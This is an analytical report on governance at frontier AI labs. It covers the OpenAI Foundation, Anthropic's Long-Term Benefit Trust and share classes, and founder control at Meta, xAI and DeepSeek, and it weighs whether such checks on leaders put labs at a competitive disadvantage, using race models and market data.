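# Do checks on their leaders put AI labs at a disadvantage against founder-controlled rivals?

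## Who can overrule the leader at each major AI company

A few companies develop the most capable artificial intelligence models, known as frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are among the leaders in the United States, and DeepSeek is one of the strongest developers in China. They compete for the same kinds of researchers, chips and customers, but differ greatly in how much power their leaders have. A nonprofit foundation can replace OpenAI's directors, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's board. Meta and xAI each have a founder who can outvote everyone else.

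People disagree about whether such checks weaken a company. Some think a leader who needs other people's consent will raise money less easily, lose researchers and release models later, and that competition will eventually eliminate the checks across the industry. Others think checks earn the trust of customers and staff, or constrain leaders so rarely that they barely disadvantage the company.

In a checked lab, a body that the founder or chief executive does not control can block major decisions or remove the lab's leaders. In a founder-controlled lab, one founder has enough votes or authority to decide alone. A hybrid lab gives some powers to an outside body and others to its founders. Few AI companies fit either of the first two definitions cleanly.

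### Boards, votes and trusts

A corporation's shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive. The board approves large decisions but leaves daily operations to management, and it relies mostly on management for information. A shareholder with more than half of the votes, called a controlling shareholder, seldom needs the board's agreement because they can usually replace directors who disagree.

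Multi-class shares let founders keep control after they have sold most of the company. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and those 10 carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, the founder has 100 votes and the other owners have 90 combined. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades.

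A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The status protects directors from investor lawsuits if they put safety ahead of profit, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a TechCrunch report. But it gives outsiders no vote, and a company can abandon it. xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023 and ended that status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. The company was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation in May 2025.

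Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, such as a donor's children, but a purpose trust has no such beneficiaries, and its trustees must use their powers to advance a stated aim. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this aim matches the company's own, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The three lawyers drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, so their account is authoritative on how the trust works but less so on its merits.

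### Removing, vetoing and being informed

Outside bodies can hold three different powers over a company's leader. One is the power to remove the leader, which usually works through the board. A trust or foundation picks the directors, who can fire the chief executive. Removal changes who will make the next decision but may not change the present one, and using it often could destroy the company.

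A veto blocks a single decision without removing anyone from their job. To use it, the holder needs a clear legal right to refuse and has to learn of the decision in time to block it.

The power to be informed cannot block a decision by itself, but the other two powers are of little use without it. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that Anthropic's charter before its stock market listing required the company to give the trust advance notice of certain steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The trust could then try to prevent the step through the directors it had elected. Under the original agreements, the trustees may also request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues add that Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect confidential customer information or to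 avoid clearly unreasonable effort.

As of December 2026, these powers lie as follows at eight leading developers.

| Company | Who elects the board | Who can fire the chief executive | Who inside the company can stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director | The board, whose members the Foundation can replace | The chief executive by default; the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release |
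| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' holding company decides the other three | The board | Management, under the board; no explicit rule sends the decision to the board or the trust |
| Google DeepMind (part of Alphabet) | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of votes | Alphabet's board, for Alphabet's chief executive; Alphabet's management, for DeepMind's | Google's management; no known outside veto |
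| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through a majority of votes | Formally the board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg and his managers; no known outside veto |
| xAI (inside SpaceX) | Elon Musk, through a majority of SpaceX's votes | Formally the board, which Musk can replace | Musk and his managers; no known outside veto |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
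| Thinking Machines | Not disclosed | Reportedly nobody without the consent of Mira Murati, its founder | Not disclosed |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder and controlling owner | Liang, who holds the post himself | Liang; no known outside veto |

### OpenAI and its foundation

Of the eight companies, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gives an outside body the widest formal powers. It began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm to raise money. In October 2025, after long negotiations with investors and two state attorneys general, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation (PBC) controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, had promised in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the nonprofit would keep its authority and receive a share of the company.

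The Foundation owns about 26 percent of the business, but its control comes from its power to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports this power, citing the company's agreement with California's attorney general. No one else, including Microsoft and the other large investors, elects any directors.

The same agreement lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee veto the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Under the company's internal rules, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group assesses a new model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. That decision stands unless the committee steps in, so the veto is a weaker check than a rule that a model cannot go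 further until a named person or body agrees.

Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the arrangement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, but she worries about how the prospect of profit affects people who serve on both boards. OpenAI has made two partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a nonvoting observer.

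### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for the listing, describes five classes of common stock (T, F, E, A and N). Two of the classes consist of one share each, and those two shares carry control over almost all decisions.

The trust holds the only Class T share, which lets the trustees elect and remove the Class T directors. Those directors fill four of the seven board seats. The share pays nothing and carries no vote on general shareholder business. In the original design, the trust elected one director of five, and its number grew as time passed and Anthropic raised money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the final prospectus, reports that the trust has had the right to four seats since February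 2026.

Anthropic picked the first trustees. Since then the sitting trustees have chosen new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Their terms last one year, and they can renew them without limit. None may have a financial stake in the company. Four of the five places had occupants at the time of the filing:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
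- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, whose arrival in October Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported.

The trustees cannot fire the chief executive or withdraw a model themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They therefore influence the company through the directors they choose and the advice they give. It is unclear whether even the board must have a say before Anthropic releases a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for this.

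The Founder LLC, a holding company whose members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders, owns the single Class F share. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes in every general shareholder vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. All the Class A shares together carry the other 49.9 percent, however many Anthropic issues.

Any four of Anthropic's seven founders decide how the holding company votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), so a proposal that four founders support passes even if every public investor opposes it. If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes follow the split among the Class A votes, and the public shareholders in effect decide. To control the holding company's vote, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs three of the other six founders, who include his sister Daniela, the company's president and the chair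 of its board.

The founders' 50.1 percent of the vote does not depend on how much of the company they own. By Lichtenberg's account, each holds about 240 million Class A shares, and a separate block of 846.8 million shares amounts to about 5 percent of Anthropic. On those figures, the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. All have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company and the same share of the vote. Amodei can also vote the shares of charitable shareholders under two irrevocable agreements, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

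The public can buy Anthropic's Class A stock, which carries one vote per share. Class N stock has the same claim on profits but no vote on general matters, and Anthropic's large business partners hold most of it. Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google owned 13.4 percent, and that neither can use its Class N shares to elect a director. Both have a different kind of leverage through their rights under supply and financing contracts.

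### When the trust and the board disagree

Anthropic's employees, apart from the co-founders, hold the Class E shares. These shares pay nothing and carry votes on only a few matters, and holders lose them if they join a competitor. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the plan as providing tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

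The trust has limited control over one of its four Class T board seats. When it names someone to that seat, or removes the occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse approval and send the matter to a staff vote. If the employees side with the committee, the appointment or removal does not go through.

The trust can choose only three directors without restriction, the same number as the founders, so it needs the disputed seat for a majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. As 凤凰网 describes the procedure, it applies only to that seat, but that is enough to deny the trust control of the board.

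Vacancies can also affect who controls the board. In late October 2026 it had six members: three elected by the trust, plus Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The trust had another seat to fill because one of its directors had resigned in May, so for several months it lacked the majority it was entitled to. Loops found that, under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

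### How the trust and the founders' control can end

The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The founders may also give up their control ten years after the listing. Once the founders' control ends, the Class A shareholders would elect three directors and the trust would still elect four. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic eventually.

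The trust has no expiry date, but it can be changed. Under the 2023 design, the trustees could amend it with the shareholders' agreement or, until the trust gained the power to elect a board majority, with the directors' agreement. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change it without the trustees. Morley and colleagues call this last route a failsafe, and the majority it required was to grow over time. For years outsiders could not learn the exact figure because the trust agreement was private. Anthropic published the agreement with its prospectus in October 2026, among the 33 exhibits that Rijo catalogued.

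Under the current rules, after the founders' control ends, the trust continues until either 85 percent of ordinary shareholders vote to abolish it or the trust decides to step aside and the board approves, according to 凤凰网.

Control of Anthropic is therefore divided. A trust that the founders do not control can elect most of the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. But the founders decide general shareholder votes, and they need only the support of the nominating committee and the staff to contest the trust's fourth seat. Under Nasdaq's rules, Anthropic is a "controlled company", meaning that one holder or group has more than half of the votes.

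### Alphabet and the founder-controlled labs

Alphabet, Google's parent company, falls between "checked" and "founder-controlled", which are better understood as two ends of a scale. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave up their executive posts in 2019, but together they still hold just over half of the votes through shares with ten votes each. The board can dismiss Sundar Pichai, the hired chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answers to Pichai. Page and Brin have the final say, though neither has a majority alone, and no trust or foundation can overrule them.

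The boards of Meta and SpaceX have the usual legal duties, but each company's leader can replace the board that supervises him. Zuckerberg, who is Meta's founder, chief executive and chairman, holds most of its shareholder votes. Musk has the same kind of majority at SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026. Liang Wenfeng founded and controls both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund it grew out of. The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as for-profit companies with no special governance structure.

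It is harder to tell who can overrule the leaders of Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, because neither company has published its voting arrangements. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started and runs Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started and runs Thinking Machines. According to press reports in 2025, Murati's vote on her company's board outweighs those of all the other directors combined, which would give her control close to Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta. Private companies don't have to publish their voting arrangements, and the shareholder agreements that often decide who sits on the board usually stay private, as Anthropic's did until it prepared to sell shares.

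## The argument that checks put a lab at a disadvantage

Of the eight developers, OpenAI and Anthropic give outside bodies the most power over their leaders. One view is that they pay for this in ways that Meta and xAI do not. The argument has four steps:

1. Checks cost a lab time, money or staff. Decisions take longer, some investors pay less or stay away, and some researchers leave for a company where they can work faster.
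2. AI developers are in a race, and even a small lag can lose a very large prize.
3. Rivals without checks do not bear the cost.
4. Checked labs therefore shrink, or they drop their checks to keep up. Either way, checks become rarer across the industry.

### Who makes the argument

People inside the labs mostly make this argument about caution. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if its models outran its safety research, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had voiced similar concerns and suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

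Some OpenAI staff agree about the race but want to end it. Leo Gao, a member of its technical staff, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that AI companies match their rivals' cuts to safety work, so all of them invest less in it than they would like and none gains much ground. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, expects these incentives to make a slowdown unlikely.

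Anthropic's chief executive accepts much of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps for slowing AI development. Anthropic took one of them alone, giving outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. The other two, limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries and an agreement with authoritarian ones, depend on other companies and governments. He argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that slowing down alone would sacrifice some. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In saying so he flatters his own company, but he also admits that caution has hurt it commercially.

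These people are talking about how fast a lab should go. Fewer have applied the argument directly to the separate question of whether an outside body should be able to overrule a lab's leader. Two law professors, Fan and Nguyen (2025), come close in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. They ask whether the unusual structures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can last while the companies race each other, and whether they help or hinder the companies' goals. They blame OpenAI's pairing of a nonprofit with a for-profit company for friction on its board and the departure of safety researchers. They propose a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board.

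Investors might also value a company less because of its legal form. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), published five months before the listing, suggested that some could discount Anthropic's stock because it is a public benefit corporation.

### What Anthropic told investors about its rivals

A prospectus lists almost everything that could go wrong, partly to protect the company from later lawsuits, so its warnings are not forecasts. Anthropic's list is unusually long. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. On the first page, Anthropic tells investors it has "a novel capital and corporate governance structure" and refers them to the risk factors about it.

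The filing's starkest statement about competition concerns recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. Mowshowitz reads this as the core of the business plan, and reads Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic will not pace its development alone. Apart from the embedded evaluators, Anthropic wants the whole industry to move together.

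The second step of the argument is that falling behind could be ruinous, as Anthropic told investors. It had commercial reasons to say so, since the claim also justifies spending very large sums on computing power. But it's hard to see why a company that believed this would accept a burdensome check that its rivals didn't face.

The prospectus also gives an example of a principle that cost money. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. According to the filing, the dispute could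 significantly harm the company's reputation and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

Refusing on principle can hurt a company whoever in it insists on the principle, so the dispute doesn't show that Anthropic's governance put it at a disadvantage. Nolan describes the refusal as the company's own, and a founder with complete control could have refused in the same way.

### A model of the race

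*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a safety race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

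The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth e times the safety level, so the expected gain is that amount multiplied by ε/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

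safety level = µ / (e × n).

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

When µ (the importance of skill relative to cutting corners on safety) and e (the enmity between teams) both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, and five teams have a 60 percent chance of disaster. A larger µ also makes the race safer, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

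More information about capabilities can make disaster more likely. In the example with two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when each team knows its own capability, and is also 67 percent when everyone's capability is public. In the public case, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to complete safety, so a lab that is far ahead can take more precautions than one with a close rival.

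The model has no boards or trusts, but a crude one is easy to add. Suppose a trust makes one of two teams keep its safety level at 0.6 while its rival stays at 0.5, again with µ and e equal to 1. The checked team's chance of winning drops from 50 to about 40 percent, and the chance of disaster drops from 50 to 46 percent. The check handicaps the lab but benefits everybody else, so people who want AI development to be safe can accept the handicap argument and still favor checks.

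In the model, teams skimp on safety because of what they value, so a board that wanted to win as badly as the founder did would choose the same safety level. A check changes the outcome only if the people who exercise it want something different from the founder. Trustees with no financial stake might, since they have less reason to mind if another company succeeds.

### Models in which rivals can hold back

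Each team in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses its safety level once. Real companies can watch each other and adjust, which can change the result. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a maximum. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness, rises steadily but more slowly than the firms can advance. When the firms are level with each other and not too far above the threshold, both pause without any government forcing them to, but once they are too far above it, they race.

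That boundary depends on how quickly safety research advances and how heavily the firms discount future profits. Even if safety research moves almost as quickly as the firms can, there is still a point beyond which they race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which credits a model of this design to Fudenberg and Koh, adds that firms find it harder to keep to a slow pace when they can hide their capabilities.

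The same work divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience for future benefits, the share of a disaster's harm that falls on other people, and competition with rivals. The argument that checks put a lab at a disadvantage concerns only competition. A lab with no competitors could still go too fast because it was impatient or because others would bear most of the harm.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries. A country that races develops AI faster than one that pauses, but in the main example it faces a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. If countries think the harm from losing control of AI would outweigh the benefit of winning, self-interest can favor a moratorium.

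Experiments with people suggest that the pressure to cut corners is strongest on whoever is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that they also responded to what their opponent had just done. In one such game, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two players choose safe or unsafe development in each round, and unsafe always pays more in that round. The player who has made the most progress wins a prize of 100, but then risks a setback, with the risk depending on how often they chose unsafe. The loser doesn't face this risk, so a player who is behind has less to fear from cutting corners. Labs may not behave like volunteers in a game, but if they do, a lab with checks on its leaders will be most tempted to loosen them just after a rival overtakes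 it.

### How much a small delay matters

A standard formula for contests shows how much depends on the second step of the argument. If two labs work at speeds s₁ and s₂, the first lab's chance of winning is

p = s₁ᵏ / (s₁ᵏ + s₂ᵏ),

where k measures how strongly winning depends on speed. When k is 0, speed is irrelevant and each lab wins half the time. When k is very large, the faster lab almost always wins.

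If a check makes a lab 10 percent slower than an otherwise equal rival (s₁ = 0.9, s₂ = 1), the slower lab wins 47 percent of the time when k is 1, 26 percent when k is 10, and under 1 percent when k is 50. Most checks would probably slow a lab by less than 10 percent. An approval that added one week to a 26-week development cycle would reduce the lab's speed by 3.7 percent.

| How much slower the checked lab is | Chance of winning at k = 1 | At k = 10 | At k = 50 |
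| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 50% | 47% | 38% |
| 3.7 percent (one extra week in 26) | 49% | 41% | 13% |
| 10 percent | 47% | 26% | 0.5% |

The same extra week is trivial in the first column and nearly fatal in the last. The argument therefore depends on k, which has no agreed estimate for frontier AI.

The ordinary market for AI models looks like a contest with a fairly low k. Mowshowitz writes that in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's models went through a rough patch in quality relative to those of OpenAI and others. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45 percent over three months, to $16.8 billion. He considers that disappointing by Anthropic's standards, but customers did not all move to whichever company was ahead. Companies also release new models often, so a lab that falls behind can take the lead with its next release.

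Recursive self-improvement could make k much higher, because a lead grows by itself if better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. If two labs start level and one lab's capability compounds at a rate 10 percent lower, the slower lab will be at 79 percent of the faster lab's level when the faster lab's capability has increased tenfold, and at 50 percent when it has increased a thousandfold. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. If he is right, evidence from earlier years may understate how far a delay now sets a lab back.

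### Whether checks slow a lab at all

The formula describes the effect of a delay, but it doesn't show whether a check causes one. A check on who makes decisions need not slow them down. Anthropic's trust elects directors, which on most days has no effect on how quickly engineers train a model. A veto like the one at OpenAI causes little delay if its holders rarely use it, although managers may prepare more carefully knowing it exists. An approval gate stops work until somebody agrees, but the reviewers can do much of their work while the model is still in training.

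Founders can also choose caution. Amodei called for slower development as a co-founder whose group holds most of the votes on general matters at Anthropic. Founder control can also protect a cautious leader from shareholders who want to go faster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that public companies face quarterly pressure to show investors progress, which leaves little room for safety work that takes months or years. A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore that pressure, while a chief executive who answers to ordinary shareholders may not be able to.

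Checks might still cause a lab to lose money or staff, even if they don't delay any releases. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to leave, according to Fan and Nguyen. Such a loss can be enormous, but the threat arose because the board used its power to remove a leader, and the staff supported that leader. A lab whose board has this power but never uses it may not face such a loss.

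### Whether rivals escape the cost, and whether checks die out

Founder control has its own drawbacks, even though Meta and xAI avoid those of a trust like Anthropic's. A company that depends on one person suffers if that person makes a bad decision or loses the public's confidence, and no one can easily correct the mistake. Anthropic lists Amodei's reputation among its risk factors, according to Nolan, and the danger is presumably greater where no one can overrule the founder. The net disadvantage of having checks, such as a trust or a safety committee, is the difference between their drawbacks and those of founder control.

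Selection also requires the difference a check makes to be large compared with the labs' other differences, such as their chips, researchers, data and customers. If the lab that loses a week in every 26 to an approval step is 10 percent faster than its rival for unrelated reasons, it wins 64 percent of the time at k = 10 and 95 percent of the time at k = 50. A higher k favors whichever lab is faster overall, which may be the one with the check. Competition could eliminate checks in the long run if they steadily slowed many labs over many rounds, but with only a handful of frontier developers, luck and talent could hide the effect for years.

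A lab whose leaders expect it to fall behind can also drop its checks before competition has harmed it. That makes the argument partly self-fulfilling. Leaders who believe it have a reason to weaken the bodies that oversee them, and those who just dislike being overruled can use it as an excuse.

### What the argument predicts

If the argument is right, a checked lab should raise less money than a founder-controlled lab with similar models and revenue, or give up a larger share of the company for the same sum. Investors would likely also ask for weaker checks as a condition of investing. A large fundraising round by a checked lab doesn't refute the argument by itself, because the lab might have raised more without its checks.

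If checks put a lab at a disadvantage, researchers should leave checked labs for founder-controlled ones more often than they move the other way, unless the checked labs pay them more to stay. Those who leave should also complain about interference or slow decisions. If they mostly leave because they think the lab is too careless, the argument has the effect of checks backwards.

If the argument is right, labs with checks on their leaders will take longer to release a model after training it. The delay will be longest where an outside body has to approve a release in advance, and close to zero where that body can only intervene afterwards or replace directors.

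If checks put labs at a disadvantage, the share of frontier labs with checks should fall over time as those labs fail or rewrite their rules. If competition is the cause, labs should loosen their checks when they fall behind or run short of money. Loosening them while rich and in the lead would be better evidence that a lab's leaders wanted more power than that competition forced the change.

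## The argument that checks are a commercial advantage

Dario Amodei thinks competition can spread good practices as well as weaken them. In his November 2026 essay, he calls this the "Race to the Top" and explains it mainly through hiring. When a candidate with several offers joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

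Amodei admits that a company that stays in front speeds up the whole field, which is a drawback because the strategy works best for the leading company, the one with the most influence over the others. He thinks a lab that isn't leading still has some influence. So a lab that wants others to follow its example has to keep up in the same race that puts cautious labs at a disadvantage.

His evidence is his own experience at a company that the story makes look good, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach (2026) points out that rival labs may have adopted similar safety frameworks because they all faced the same regulatory pressure.

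The practice in Amodei's story also doesn't have to be a check on a lab's leaders, since recruits might like a safety policy just as much if a founder chose it alone. In September, Amodei described the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". But a trust or an independent board helps a lab compete only if customers or staff value the limit on its leaders' power in itself.

### Why buyers might pay for a limit on the seller

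In 1980, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave a reason why checks might be a commercial advantage, in explaining why nonprofits exist. People sometimes pay for things whose quality they cannot judge, a problem he called contract failure. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives foreign famine relief and nursing care as examples. A donor can't easily see whether the food arrived, and a for-profit supplier could keep the money it saved by sending less. A nonprofit is not allowed to pay out its profits to the people who control it, so they have less to gain from cheating.

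Suppose a manager could save $10 million by secretly lowering quality, at an expected cost of $6 million in penalties and lost reputation. A manager who keeps the whole saving can expect to gain $4 million by cheating. If the rules let the manager benefit from only half the saving, cheating leads to an expected loss of $1 million. Buyers who understand this should prefer the restricted seller. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) built on Hansmann's work to explain why even a selfish entrepreneur might start a nonprofit. The founder gives up some of the profit and gains the confidence of customers, donors and employees.

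A promise is also worth more if it is hard to break. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic softened its central safety commitment in February 2026. Anthropic didn't need the consent of customers who had relied on that commitment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is much harder to undo, but it commits Anthropic to less. Customers know that people without a financial stake choose most of the directors, but they have to guess what those directors would do for them.

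Contract failure applies only partly to AI. A company can compare two models on the same task, but it can't easily tell what a lab does with the company's data, whether the lab will raise prices once the company depends on it, or how a model will behave in a rare and dangerous situation, so governance could matter to buyers. But Anthropic and OpenAI both have shareholders who expect to profit, and many of the people who run the two labs expect to profit too. Anthropic's trustees can't hold a financial stake in the company, but its managers can.

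Scholars also dispute how far the theory applies to ordinary customers. In a reply to a critic, Hansmann (1981) stressed that contract failure is much weaker for the services commercial nonprofits typically sell than for those donors pay for. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* would apply the theory only to donors. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profit firms. A limit on profits reduces what a manager can earn by being honest as well as by cheating, so its net effect on behavior is unclear. AI labs sell services to paying customers, the group to which the theory applies least.

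### What businesses choose, and why

Estimates of which lab businesses prefer differ widely, and two prominent ones come from the labs' investors. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, published *2026* (2026), an annual report on corporate AI spending. Wang, Kahl and Xu's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (2026) reports a survey of executives at 100 large companies for the venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI. Two other estimates come from sources with no declared stake in either lab. Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) reports a survey by the news site VentureBeat, and Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) uses payments data from Ramp, a corporate card company.

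| Source and date | Who produced it | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Investor in OpenAI | Large companies using the lab's models in production | 44% | 78% |
| Marshall, August 2026 | News site | Companies naming the lab's platform as their main one for AI agents | 11% | 33% |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Corporate card company | Ramp's business customers paying the lab | 44.8% | 40.6% |
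| Menlo Ventures, November 2026 | Investor in Anthropic | Business spending on direct access to models | 55% | 31% |

Each investor ranked its own company first. That may partly reflect which companies they counted, since a16z left out startups that make AI coding tools, a market where Anthropic is strong. The independent figures have weaknesses too. VentureBeat's respondents chose to take part, and the leading platform in its survey changed from one wave to the next. Marshall notes that Ramp's data leaves out large companies that manage their spending elsewhere.

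On Menlo's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI took 86 percent of this spending, Google took 9 percent, and everyone else shared 5 percent. The two labs whose outside bodies have the most power therefore dominate the market. But they also had some of the strongest models, and Menlo's explanation is that "money follows capability". Wang and colleagues likewise credit Anthropic's gains to its most advanced models, which 75 percent of its customers in the survey were using.

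Changes over a few months are more informative, because a lab's models change much faster than its governance. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that Anthropic took the lead among Ramp's customers in May, but that companies switched easily according to performance, price and restrictions on data. Chang's *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI was gaining ground as Anthropic's new flagship sold less well than expected. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's difficult quarter to several unpopular models, a strong OpenAI model, and problems over Fable's data retention. Buyers must partly take data retention on trust, but they can object to a data policy without knowing who elects the board.

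Musk's founder-controlled lab grew fastest in October, when the share of Ramp's customers paying it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. Kharazian attributes the growth to the lab's coding product, a popular agent and its large supply of computing power, and expects the lab to put pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. Its share is still small, but Musk's control did not keep those buyers away.

Buyers mostly cite results as their reasons for choosing a vendor. BigDATAwire (2025) summarized a Menlo survey of 150 technical leaders as showing that performance determines the choice. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites a survey of 820 decision-makers in which the leading measures of success were productivity (55 percent) and lower costs (51 percent).

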